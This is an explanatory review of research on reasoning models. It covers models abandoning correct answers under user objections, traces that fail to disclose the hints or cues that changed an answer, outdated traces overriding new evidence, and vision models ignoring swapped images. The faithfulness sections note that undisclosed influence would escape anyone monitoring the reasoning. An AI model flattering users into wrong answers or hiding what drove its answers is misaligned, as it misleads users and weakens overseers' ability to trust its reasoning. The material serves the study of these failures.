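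The reasoning models differed from each other by much more than this. R1 gave a wrong answer at least once on 260 of the 643 questions it had first answered correctly, or 40%. The figure was 52% for Claude 4.5 and only 5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective objections for every model, while claiming expertise was generally the least effective. GPT-4o is not a matched control for any of the nine reasoning models, so the study shows that many of them resist objections well but not that reasoning training is the cause.

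### The same model with thinking on and off

A later study by the same three researchers, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), controls the comparison more closely by putting Qwen3-32B through eight rounds of objections with thinking on and off.

| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, general-knowledge questions | 30.1% | 12.0% |
| Flip rate, harder exam questions | 37.1% | 17.5% |
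| Reasoning still right at the first flip, general knowledge | 12.8% | 50.7% |
| Reasoning still right at the first flip, harder questions | 14.6% | 50.0% |

Qwen3's thinking mode cut the flip rate by more than half on both sets of questions. The two modes may have initially answered different questions correctly, and switching thinking off does not make Qwen3 an instruction-tuned model, but the result is strong evidence that reasoning at inference time can help a model keep a correct answer.

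The last two rows show that in about half of the cases where the thinking model first gave in, its trace had still reached the right answer. For example, one question asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After the user asked "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again in its trace and concluded that the answer was C, but then answered D.

The researchers had a language model read the traces and identify the answer each one reached. GPT-4o, as an independent judge, agreed with 86% of the labels in these mismatched cases and clearly disagreed with only 1%. In 84% of the mismatches, the right letter was the most probable next token just before the model gave its answer, so the failure seems to occur very late.

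When the researchers tried to fix this by making the answer match the trace, they spoiled more answers than they corrected. Traces written under pressure also contained the user's wrong suggestion, which made them an unreliable guide.

Li and colleagues argue that reasoning creates this gap between trace and answer. Whether a model reasons in a separate channel also seems to matter. GPT-OSS-20B, which does, had a similar rate of 52.9% on the harder questions, while Gemma-4-31B, which reasoned within its ordinary reply, had a rate of about 20%. Without thinking, a model writes less text in which a right conclusion could appear alongside a wrong answer.

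### When thinking makes yielding more likely

Results are less favourable when the user states a belief with the question instead of objecting afterwards. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "I believe the answer is No" to 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese searches. They tested Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite with reasoning on and off, and allowed the answers "yes", "no" and "uncertain".

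The researchers asked each model the same question with and without the user's belief, in the same mode, and compared the two answers. The table shows how reasoning changed the effect of a user's wrong belief.

| Change after the user states a wrong belief | Qwen | DeepSeek | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | More often with reasoning | Less often | Less often |
| Right to uncertain | Less often | Less often | Less often |
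| Uncertain to wrong | More often with reasoning | More often | More often |

With reasoning on, Qwen changed 56.1% of its uncertain answers to the wrong answer when the user expressed a wrong belief, and Doubao changed 39.8%. Reasoning may have made the models more likely to commit to an answer, which helps them keep a right answer but also leads them to replace an uncertain answer with a wrong one when the user suggests it.

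Telling the models to judge the facts independently did not solve the problem either. It raised Qwen's accuracy with reasoning on by 7.2 points but did not improve the other two models' accuracy. Some answers changed from right to uncertain.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) also found mixed results. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, and the user then contradicted each answer. The reasoning-tuned R1 switched from right to wrong less often than the instruction-tuned V3 (19.5% of trials against 27.5%), but OpenAI's reasoning-tuned o3 did so more often than its instruction-tuned GPT-4.1 (18.0% against 13.0%).

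Much of that last difference arises because GPT-4.1 had fewer right answers to lose. It was right on only 56% of the reviews at first, compared with 73.5% for o3. The two models lost almost the same share of their initially right answers, at 23% and 24%.

The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. With only two possible answers, every switch changes a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one. The reported switches imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points on average, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3 points. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than those from the Qwen3-32B experiment.

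### How often the reasoning mentions the hint

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models report what changed their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a cue pointing to one option, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. In the cases where the model switched to the cued option, they had GPT-4o check whether the model's reasoning described the cue's influence. Repeating the professor's opinion was not enough.

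R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for V3. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so V3 also had a chance to mention the cue. Google's reasoning model described the influence in 68% of cases and Alibaba's in 47%, compared with 13% for the best instruction-tuned model tested.

The advantage remains when false reports of influence are counted against the models. Reasoning models wrote traces two to five times as long, which could produce such reports, so Chua and Evans also checked how often a reported influence was real. When R1 reported being influenced by the professor cue, its answer had actually switched in 63% of cases. On F1, which combines this precision with the disclosure rate, R1 scored 61 and V3 scored 12.

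Training may explain the difference. R1's reinforcement learning mostly rewarded correct final answers, whereas developers of instruction-tuned models often use a reward model that scores the whole response. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for such a reward model, and it usually scored responses that concealed the cue's influence higher than ones that described it. This evidence is indirect because they did not have the developers' actual reward models.

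Training a model on another model's responses can teach it to disclose what influenced its answers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's responses mentioned the professor's influence 48% of the time, far more often than the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama did.

These rates come from artificial hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that thinking models' traces were generally more faithful, though not entirely so. Chen, Benton and colleagues reached a cautious conclusion in their study of planted hints, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

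A trace can still be informative when it does not mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives examples in which a hint visibly changed the reasoning. In one, the model reinterpreted "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear, which helped it reach the hinted answer. A reader could see that the argument went wrong at this step, but not why the model took it.

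### Why disclosing a hint is not resisting it

The 59% and 7% cover only cases in which the model had already switched its answer, so they don't measure how often it switched. Chua and Evans measured that separately, and the two results often differ.

| Cue | Switched to the cued answer: V3 / R1 | Described the influence when switching: V3 / R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 15.3% / 18.7% | 6.5% / 59.4% |
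| Long argument for an option | 15.1% / 10.5% | 0% / 34.1% |
| Black square beside an option | 20.4% / 12.9% | 0.8% / 25.2% |
| Wrongly labelled example | 15.2% / 9.5% | 0% / 25.4% |
| "Are you sure?" | 22.4% / 4.5% | 0% / 0% |

R1 disclosed the professor cue's influence far more often, but it was no more resistant to the cue and may have been slightly less so. It was far more resistant to "Are you sure?", but never disclosed the question's influence when it did switch answers. Some of those few switches may have been chance, because R1 also switched 1.3% of its answers after a neutral change to the prompt.

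With the professor cue, about 8% of R1's answers and 14% of V3's changed without the model describing the cue's influence (the switching rate multiplied by the share of switches that went unacknowledged). Someone monitoring the reasoning would therefore miss fewer of R1's switches, but R1 would have been no better than V3 for users who only wanted a right answer.

In the other pairs, the reasoning model wasn't consistently better at resisting the user's influence. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ switched to a wrongly labelled answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 7.4% for Qwen-72B-Instruct, even though it disclosed the influence more often. QwQ has less than half as many parameters, so size may explain some of the difference. Google's two models each switched about 31% of the time after "Are you sure?", and neither ever mentioned the question's influence.

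### Hints that arrive outside the user's message

Even for one model, the disclosure rate depends on where the hint appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open reasoning models with cues about the user's preferences. One question was about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue indicated the user's politics. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material from which the model had to infer it.

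The researchers counted a cue as disclosed only if the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models disclosed cues less often when they had to infer the preference and when the cue came from a tool instead of the user's message. The drop for tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A rate measured with hints in the user's message may therefore greatly overstate how often a model would disclose cues in emails and search results.

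Telling the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between the two locations for seven models and widened it for four. The narrowing was not an improvement for four of the seven, because it came mainly from undisclosed influence from the user's message becoming more common.

Gema and colleagues combine the two measures in one formula:

undisclosed influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

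If half of a model's answers follow the cue and the model discloses this in 40% of those cases, then 30% of all its answers follow the cue without disclosure. Raising the disclosure rate to 80% reduces that share to 10%, although half of the answers still follow the cue.

When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models from low to high, the models similarly disclosed the cue's influence more often but followed it almost as often as before. The judge may have found more disclosures simply because the traces were longer. Higher effort did not consistently reduce undisclosed influence in DeepSeek V4 Pro or Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab. The study tested preferences rather than facts and included no instruction-tuned models, so it does not show whether reasoning-tuned or instruction-tuned models give more accurate answers.

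## When new evidence contradicts the model's own earlier reasoning

A model's own reasoning trace can mislead it, just as documents and users can. Once a trace states a conclusion, the model can copy it instead of working out the answer again from the evidence. This is harmless while the conclusion agrees with the evidence, but if the evidence changes after the model has written the trace, the trace becomes a source that competes with the new evidence.

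This is a practical problem for agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps and often saves notes for later. An agent might read a price list, note which supplier is cheapest and reuse the note a week later, after the prices have changed. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated note can remain highly relevant to the task, so the agent may still retrieve it.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later message implicitly makes an earlier one obsolete. In the main example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg without referring to cycling. An assistant planning the user's commute should take the injury into account. The best model answered only 55.2% of the test questions correctly, and models often found the newer information without acting on it. However, these scenarios test how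 models handle outdated facts about the user, not outdated conclusions from their own reasoning.

### Four pairings of trace and evidence

In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) tested the model's own conclusions directly. They took questions from MuSiQue and HotpotQA, another dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. For each question, they made a copy of the supporting paragraphs and replaced the right answer in it with a plausible wrong one. They kept the original and edited versions only if another model could get the intended answer from each, which left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.

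The model being tested then wrote one trace from each version. The researchers discarded any pair in which a trace failed to state its own version's answer or also named the other one. Finally, they combined each trace with each version of the evidence. If the question is where the invented novelist Clara Venn was born, and the edited page has Bristol instead of Leeds, the four combinations are:

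| | Trace written from the original page | Trace written from the edited page |
|---|---|---|
| **Model now sees the original page** | Match: both support Leeds | Conflict: the page supports Leeds, the trace Bristol |
| **Model now sees the edited page** | Conflict: the page supports Bristol, the trace Leeds | Match: both support Bristol |

The matching cells measure ordinary accuracy, and the conflicting cells show which source the answer follows. The researchers counted the current page's answer as correct in both conflicting cells, so the test measures whether a model follows the context. In the lower-left cell, a model must give up a true answer to be marked correct.

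### Continuing the old thinking or starting a separate call

Li and colleagues had the models answer in two ways. In continuation, they gave the model a prompt with the question and the current evidence, then placed the old trace where the model normally writes its thinking. They closed that thinking block, and the model gave a short answer. In a separate call, they turned thinking off and sent a new request that presented the old trace as ordinary user text and ended with the current evidence.

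Both methods used the same traces and evidence, and neither let the model reason further. In one case, Google's small Gemma4-E4B wrote a trace from a page that had been edited to change comedian Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. When the researchers restored the original page, the model repeated the edited birthplace in continuation but gave the original one in a separate call.

The table shows how often each model followed the current evidence in a conflict, and how many points of accuracy a trace added when it agreed with the evidence.

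| Dataset and model | Followed current evidence: continuation / separate call | Accuracy gained from a matching trace: continuation / separate call |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-20B | 24.0% / 78.0% | 4.7 / 4.7 points |
| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% / 74.2% | 5.2 / 8.3 points |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 14.1% / 60.1% | 6.6 / 3.7 points |
| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS-20B | 11.8% / 62.1% | 13.7 / 11.1 points |
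| MuSiQue, Gemma4-E4B | 9.5% / 59.5% | 14.4 / 19.0 points |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 10.7% / 40.7% | 14.1 / 9.6 points |

A separate call made the models follow the current evidence 29.9 to 60.6 points more often, but the benefit of a matching trace differed by at most 4.7 points between the two methods. Researchers often test whether a model uses its reasoning by deleting the trace and measuring how much accuracy drops. That test would have shown almost no difference between these two methods, even though they handle conflicts very differently.

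The separate call also reduced accuracy little, if at all, when the trace was right. With matching evidence, the call lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma4-E4B by at most 1.9 points and raised that of Qwen3-14B.

Increasing model size helped much less. On the HotpotQA pairs common to all four Qwen3 sizes, continuation followed the current evidence 8.7% of the time with the 4-billion-parameter model and 21.4% with the 32-billion-parameter model. On MuSiQue, the rates were 4.3% and 18.6%.

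All the models followed the current evidence more often when it was the original text than when it was the edited version. The difference was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model that the researchers tested only with separate calls. It followed the original text in 77.9% of conflicts but the edited text in only 38.9%. The model may have remembered the true answer, which would reinforce a trace that stated it, or the edited text may still have contained hints of the original answer. Even so, for all three models tested with both methods, the separate call had an advantage whether the current evidence was original or edited.

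### Why the old conclusion wins

Most of a reasoning trace's value comes from its last line, which usually states the conclusion. Li and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models the full evidence along with different parts of their own traces. The table shows the models' exact-match scores on MuSiQue.

| Trace supplied | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Last line only | 30.0% | 34.7% |
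| Everything except the last line | 21.4% | 32.2% |
| None | 18.2% | 25.6% |

The last line alone was almost as useful as the whole trace. For Qwen3-14B, the earlier lines were also worth several points, so they must have contained some of the same information.

A model that relies on the conclusion in a reasoning trace will also copy a wrong conclusion. When the researchers replaced the right answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, 40% to 64% of the Qwen3 models' previously right answers became wrong, although the full evidence was still in the prompt. Deleting the reasoning step closest to the evidence made only 5% to 16% wrong.

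Prompt order explains much of the difference between the two methods. Continuation puts the trace last, while a separate call puts the evidence last. The researchers therefore tried a separate call with the evidence first. In another version, they kept the usual order but told the model the trace was its own earlier reasoning.

| Followed current evidence, HotpotQA | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma4-E4B | Qwen3-14B |
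|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 24.0% | 13.6% | 14.1% |
| Separate call, trace last | 70.8% | 37.8% | 28.8% |
| Separate call, evidence last | 78.0% | 74.2% | 60.1% |
| Same, with the trace labelled as the model's own | 81.2% | 78.0% | 66.2% |

Across both datasets, putting the trace last removed 60% to 91% of the separate call's advantage for Gemma and Qwen. GPT-OSS-20B kept most of the advantage, so for that model the advantage depended more on whether the trace was in the thinking block or on the accompanying instruction. The experiment changed these two together, so it can't separate their effects. Telling the models that the trace was their own made them follow it slightly less, so they don't seem to favour a conclusion merely because it is presented as their own.

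The separate call was less effective when the prompt included irrelevant paragraphs. With the original distractors back in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of following the current evidence on MuSiQue fell from 62.1% to 41.3%, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 40.7% to 25.3%. Both models then followed the outdated trace more often than the evidence. Gemma4-E4B's rate fell less, from 59.5% to 52.7%.

### Checking the trace or reasoning afresh

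As a possible remedy, Li and colleagues told the model to check each step of its old reasoning against the evidence and to follow the evidence if the two disagreed. In another version, they had the model reason again from the current evidence and included the old trace as notes that might be outdated or wrong.

| Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA | Followed the old trace | Followed current evidence | Average tokens, including the old trace |
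|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 72.2% | 14.1% | 77 |
| Continuation with an instruction to check | 73.6% | 12.9% | 77 |
| Reasoning afresh | 4.4% | 86.6% | 145 |

The instruction had no useful effect, probably because the model had no room to carry it out. The old trace averaged 68 tokens, and the model added only about nine, barely enough for an answer. Reasoning afresh gave it that room, but this version also put the evidence after the old trace and warned that the trace might be wrong. The separate call is therefore a fairer comparison, because it also put the evidence last. The model followed the evidence in 60.1% of these conflicts with the separate call and in 86.6% when it reasoned afresh. The second figure is close to the 90.2% accuracy of the model's original reasoning on the same evidence.

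Evidence also helps more if it arrives before the model reasons. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B scored 35.0% when irrelevant paragraphs were present throughout. Removing them just before the answer raised the score to 39.5%, and removing them before the model wrote its reasoning trace raised it to 47.0%.

A related test used traces that GPT-OSS-20B had written from irrelevant paragraphs alone. It covered HotpotQA questions that the model got wrong both in continuation and in a separate call. Adding the right paragraphs beside the old trace corrected 4.1% of the answers in continuation and 32.4% in a separate call. Replacing the old trace with a new one written from the right paragraphs corrected about 50% with either method, so the choice of method mattered only when the bad trace was in the prompt.

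### Changes in the middle of reasoning

New evidence can arrive while a model is still reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) altered a detail in mathematics and programming problems, gave the problems to reasoning models, and inserted a correction partway through the reasoning trace. The models could then continue reasoning for as long as they needed.

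Accuracy still fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. About 80% of the errors came from what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questions the correction and continues solving the original problem. In one example, the correction changed the lowest possible score in a contest from 0 to 1, but the model kept returning to the original wording.

Some suspicion is reasonable because the correction appeared in the middle of the model's own thinking, but the system prompt had told the models to expect updates from the user. Adding a few sentences in the model's voice saying it had verified the update solved the problem on two easier mathematics sets, but only partly solved it on competition problems and programming. GPT-OSS-20B rarely doubted the corrections. Among the Qwen3 models, the 8B and 32B versions responded appropriately, while the 1.7B version struggled even with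 simple problems.

Having room to reason doesn't help a model much if it continues from a bad start. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted several kinds of bad reasoning into the thinking of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then let them continue. The inserted reasoning solved the given question incorrectly, solved a slightly altered question, or addressed a different question entirely.

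When asked, most of the models could identify reasoning about a different question as unhelpful. But they usually continued the same reasoning when it appeared in their own thinking, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 92%. An instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points, even though these models had room to act on it. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the bad reasoning helped more, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and full-length reasoning about an altered question. Even then, accuracy reached at most about half its normal level.

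Yang and colleagues read 30 of the cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after being started on a different question. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered but only rechecked steps within the wrong question. Larger models also recovered less well from short passages of irrelevant reasoning, and the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

A single wrong step does less damage. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step typically lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 3.7% to 11.4%, but did not affect the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that models recovered more often when the error was larger and when the preceding text contained more evidence for the correct value.

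A model sometimes gives the right answer without correcting an error in its reasoning trace. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of R1-distilled models. On a set of school mathematics problems, the models corrected the error in fewer than 6% of traces, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer even though the trace remained wrong. In one case, the answer in the trace was $20, but the model then correctly answered $18.

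Here the models' answers departed from a stale conclusion instead of repeating it. This pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, which suggests the models weren't simply solving the problem again in their answers. It was much rarer when the mistakes were the models' own. On the unaltered problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion 17.5% of the time, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases.

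### What reasoning training changes

Li and colleagues compared ways of answering and had no instruction-tuned control group, so their experiment doesn't show whether reasoning training makes models more or less likely to repeat a stale conclusion. They also kept the traces short by asking Qwen3 for a few concise steps and running GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort, so the results may not apply to traces of many thousands of tokens. But with the same weights, trace and evidence, GPT-OSS-20B followed the current evidence in 24% or 78% of conflicts, depending on how it was asked to answer. A difference of that size between two models could come entirely from the answer setup, so studies need to report the setup they used.

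Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, provides a better test of training. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The gap between the two is the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

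A model has a blind spot of 0% if it recovers from errors in its own response as well as it does from errors in the user's message, and 100% if it never recovers from its own. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a blind spot of 97%. A reasoning-tuned model distilled from R1 on the same Llama base scored 69.2% when the error was in the user's message and 59.9% when it was in its own response, a blind spot of 13%. On trivial questions, however, the distilled model still had a blind spot of 49%.

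Other closely matched pairs show the same advantage. The table gives average accuracy across three problem sets when the error was in the model's own response. Tsui also tested the first model or mode in each pair with "Wait" added after the error.

| Pair | Without reasoning training or thinking | Same, with "Wait" added | With reasoning training or thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 / R1-0528 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
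| Phi-4 / Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off / on | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

A single word nearly closed the gap in most pairs, so the models without reasoning training could often fix the error but didn't start doing so unprompted. Tsui traces this to their training data. The typical example in several ordinary instruction datasets contained no words such as "wait" and "however", but in two large reasoning datasets it contained 30 to 170 of them. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%.

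The model could find the errors in this test by checking its work against the question. A reasoning trace that new evidence has made stale may contain no such errors, because each step followed correctly from the evidence available at the time. The model can find the problem only by comparing the trace with the new evidence, which is a different skill from catching its own errors.

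## When an image contradicts the text

A vision-language model converts images into tokens and processes them alongside text. When two text passages conflict, a model may prefer one for its length, format or wording, and researchers struggle to tell which of these mattered. Images make a clearer test because the misleading text conflicts with a picture rather than with another passage. If a photograph shows a black cap, a sentence calls it red and the model answers "red", the sentence is the likely cause. Researchers can also blank out or replace the picture without changing the text of the prompt.

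A wrong answer could also mean that the model misread the image. The better experiments therefore use only questions that the model answers correctly from the image when there is no misleading text.

### Reasoning models and their backbones

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models of 3 or 7 billion parameters with their backbones, the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. On five perception benchmarks, all eight reasoning models did worse than their backbones. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

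The type of training also seemed to matter. On four benchmarks, the backbone scored highest, models trained only with reinforcement learning came next, and models that had first imitated reasoning examples came last. On the researchers' own benchmark, the four 7-billion-parameter models trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 62% on perception, compared with 57% for the two that had also imitated examples. At 3 billion parameters, both groups scored about 51%.

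Comparing a model with its backbone controls for size, architecture and earlier training, but not for the effect of extra training itself. Any further training can erode skills it doesn't exercise, whether or not the examples contain reasoning, and the reasoning training for one model, MM-R1, used only 6,000 mathematics problems. A stricter comparison would use the same backbone trained on the same questions and images without the reasoning. Liu and colleagues didn't train such a model, and they describe their conclusions about training data as observational. Their benchmarks also mostly measure perception, not whether a model follows text that contradicts the image.

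In this study, the reasoning models paid less attention to the image than the backbones did, and longer reasoning reduced this attention further. Accuracy on perception questions typically rose with a little reasoning and then fell with more, while accuracy on mathematics questions improved with longer reasoning. Leaving the reasoning block empty made the reasoning models worse at both, so the best amount of reasoning for perception was small but not zero.

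*SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on first-person behaviour and body movement, suggests why more reasoning has limited value for perception. Reasoning helped most with counting movements or telling them apart, but changed results only modestly on questions about time. It seems to help a model use visual information it has already extracted, but not recover information it missed.

### Reinforcement learning without the right images

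Reasoning training may do little to improve how a model uses images because the usual reward depends on the final answer. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems with the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1. In some runs, they replaced every training image with a blank one or a random one from the dataset. The table shows average scores on four visual mathematics benchmarks, where all models were tested with the correct images.

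| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the backbone | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Correct images | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Random images | 42.5% | 54.2% |

Training on blank images produced about half of the usual improvement in the smaller model and most of it in the larger one. A model earns the same reward for a correct answer whether it reads the diagram, relies on the text alone, or gets the answer by luck.

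The trained models still relied on images. When Zhang and colleagues blanked out the images in the benchmarks, the smaller backbone lost 40% of its score and the version trained on correct images lost 42%. Both larger models lost 43%. Reinforcement learning made the models better at these problems but left their dependence on the images about the same.

### Swapping the image after the model has reasoned

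The clearest comparisons use matched Instruct and Thinking versions of the same model. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such versions with a method called VisualSwap. It used 800 pairs of very similar images, mostly mathematical diagrams and figures from other subjects, where the same question had a different answer for each image. After a model had reasoned about one image, the researchers replaced it with the other, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning, and let the model continue.

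| Model | Instruct: normal / after swap | Thinking: normal / after swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% / 46.6% | 76.0% / 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5% / 49.6% | 81.1% / 26.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% / 61.8% | 84.9% / 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 81.1% / 61.3% | 88.8% / 34.1% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 63.3% / 29.0% | 79.9% / 19.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4% / 21.4% | 69.8% / 27.4% |

Every Thinking version was more accurate than its Instruct counterpart in normal use and lost more accuracy after the swap. The researchers describe Thinking models as nearly three times as vulnerable. That fits the three larger Qwen pairs, but in the other pairs the Thinking version's accuracy fell only 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as the Instruct version's. Kimi's Thinking version remained more accurate than its Instruct version even after the swap.

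The amount of old reasoning explains at least part of the loss of accuracy. The largest Qwen Thinking model scored 88.8% when the researchers kept none of it, and its accuracy fell steadily to 34.1% as they restored the full text. Two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 28.6% and 27.5% after the swap, slightly below the 29.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself.

The result also depends on when the image is swapped. In a stricter test, the researchers prompted the Instruct models to reflect with phrases such as "wait", then swapped the image where a model had written such a phrase itself. The two 8-billion-parameter versions scored about the same (34.9% for Instruct and 35.2% for Thinking), but at the largest size Instruct still led by 53.1% to 35.3%.

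The Thinking models could still read the new image. When the user asked for another look in a new message, their scores recovered and passed those of the Instruct models:

| Accuracy after the swap | Instruct: continuing / new message | Thinking: continuing / new message |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.6% / 58.2% | 36.6% / 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 61.3% / 77.9% | 34.1% / 85.4% |

How the model is asked to answer can decide the result, as in the text-only experiment with outdated traces. Here it even determined which kind of model looked more faithful to the evidence.

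Shi and colleagues found that the user's request raised attention to the image roughly twice as much as the model's statement that it would check it. When they doubled the weight on the image, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Thinking model and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the Instruct version, which nearly eliminated the gap between them.

### What the model reuses

In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same image pairs to study what a model relies on when it doesn't update its answer. They kept only the questions that a model could answer correctly from either image. In one test, they put the model's reasoning about the old image into the conversation as a finished reply. The user then asked the question again, with either the new image or no image.

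| Pair | Repeated the old answer, no image: Instruct / Thinking | Gave the new answer, new image: Instruct / Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.8% / 53.3% | 44.9% / 22.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.9% / 56.6% | 60.0% / 31.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 97.2% / 96.7% | 56.9% / 52.5% |
| Average | 83.6% / 68.9% | 53.9% / 35.6% |

The Thinking versions were less likely to update their answers to match the new image, but they were also less likely to repeat the old answer when they had no image. They therefore don't seem to rely more on their earlier text in general. Fan and colleagues conclude that the difference appears when the current image conflicts with the old reasoning.

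However, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking rarely kept its old answer when shown the new image. It gave the new answer 22.6% of the time and the old one 7.0% of the time. About 70% of its responses matched neither, even though it had solved the same questions before. Some of these responses may have been unfinished. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers capped responses at 256 tokens, which is very short for a Thinking model, and a similar cap here would lower its score. The same model scored 67.5% when Shi and colleagues had the user ask it to look again, so the 35.6% average is weak evidence that Thinking models keep their old answers.

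The evidence is stronger when the model continues its old reasoning within the same reply. In that case, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B repeated the old answer 56.2% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the Instruct version. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 47.2% and 19.6%.

The problem also occurs without an image swap. Fan and colleagues had the models retry questions they had got wrong on their own, with or without their mistaken reasoning in view. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking corrected 25.6% of its errors with that reasoning in view and 52.0% without it, a larger gap than the Instruct version's 42.3% and 61.4%.

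To find out which part of the old reasoning was responsible, the researchers removed the sentences that carried evidence. They identified these by fixed rules, such as selecting any sentence with a number, an answer option, a visual term like "triangle" or a reasoning word like "therefore". As a control, they removed a similar amount of other text. The table shows averages for 16 models.

| Old reasoning supplied | Gave the new answer | Repeated the old answer | Neither |
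|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 14.3% | 78.8% | 8.4% |
| Other text removed | 15.8% | 77.1% | 8.6% |
| Evidence-bearing sentences removed | 59.5% | 14.6% | 26.5% |

Removing other text made almost no difference, but removing these sentences made a large one. Removing them stopped the old answer more often than it produced the new one, since responses that matched neither became three times as common.

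Removing only the final answer barely changed which answer the models preferred. This seems to conflict with the text-only experiment, where the last line accounted for most of a trace's value. The definition of evidence may explain part of the difference. The rules counted sentences containing words such as "answer" or "therefore" as evidence, so removing evidence probably also removed earlier statements of the conclusion.

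Even after a model had switched to the new answer, the old reasoning could lead it to switch back. In such cases, the researchers deleted the new evidence the model had written down and let it continue with the new image still available. It returned to the old answer 69.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% when the old reasoning had never been in the conversation.

Fan and colleagues' remedy, the Fresh-State Attention Firewall, adds a request to answer from the current image and blocks the model from attending to its old reasoning while it processes that request and writes its answer. The block has to cover the request too, because the model could otherwise pick up the old content while processing the request and carry it into the answer.

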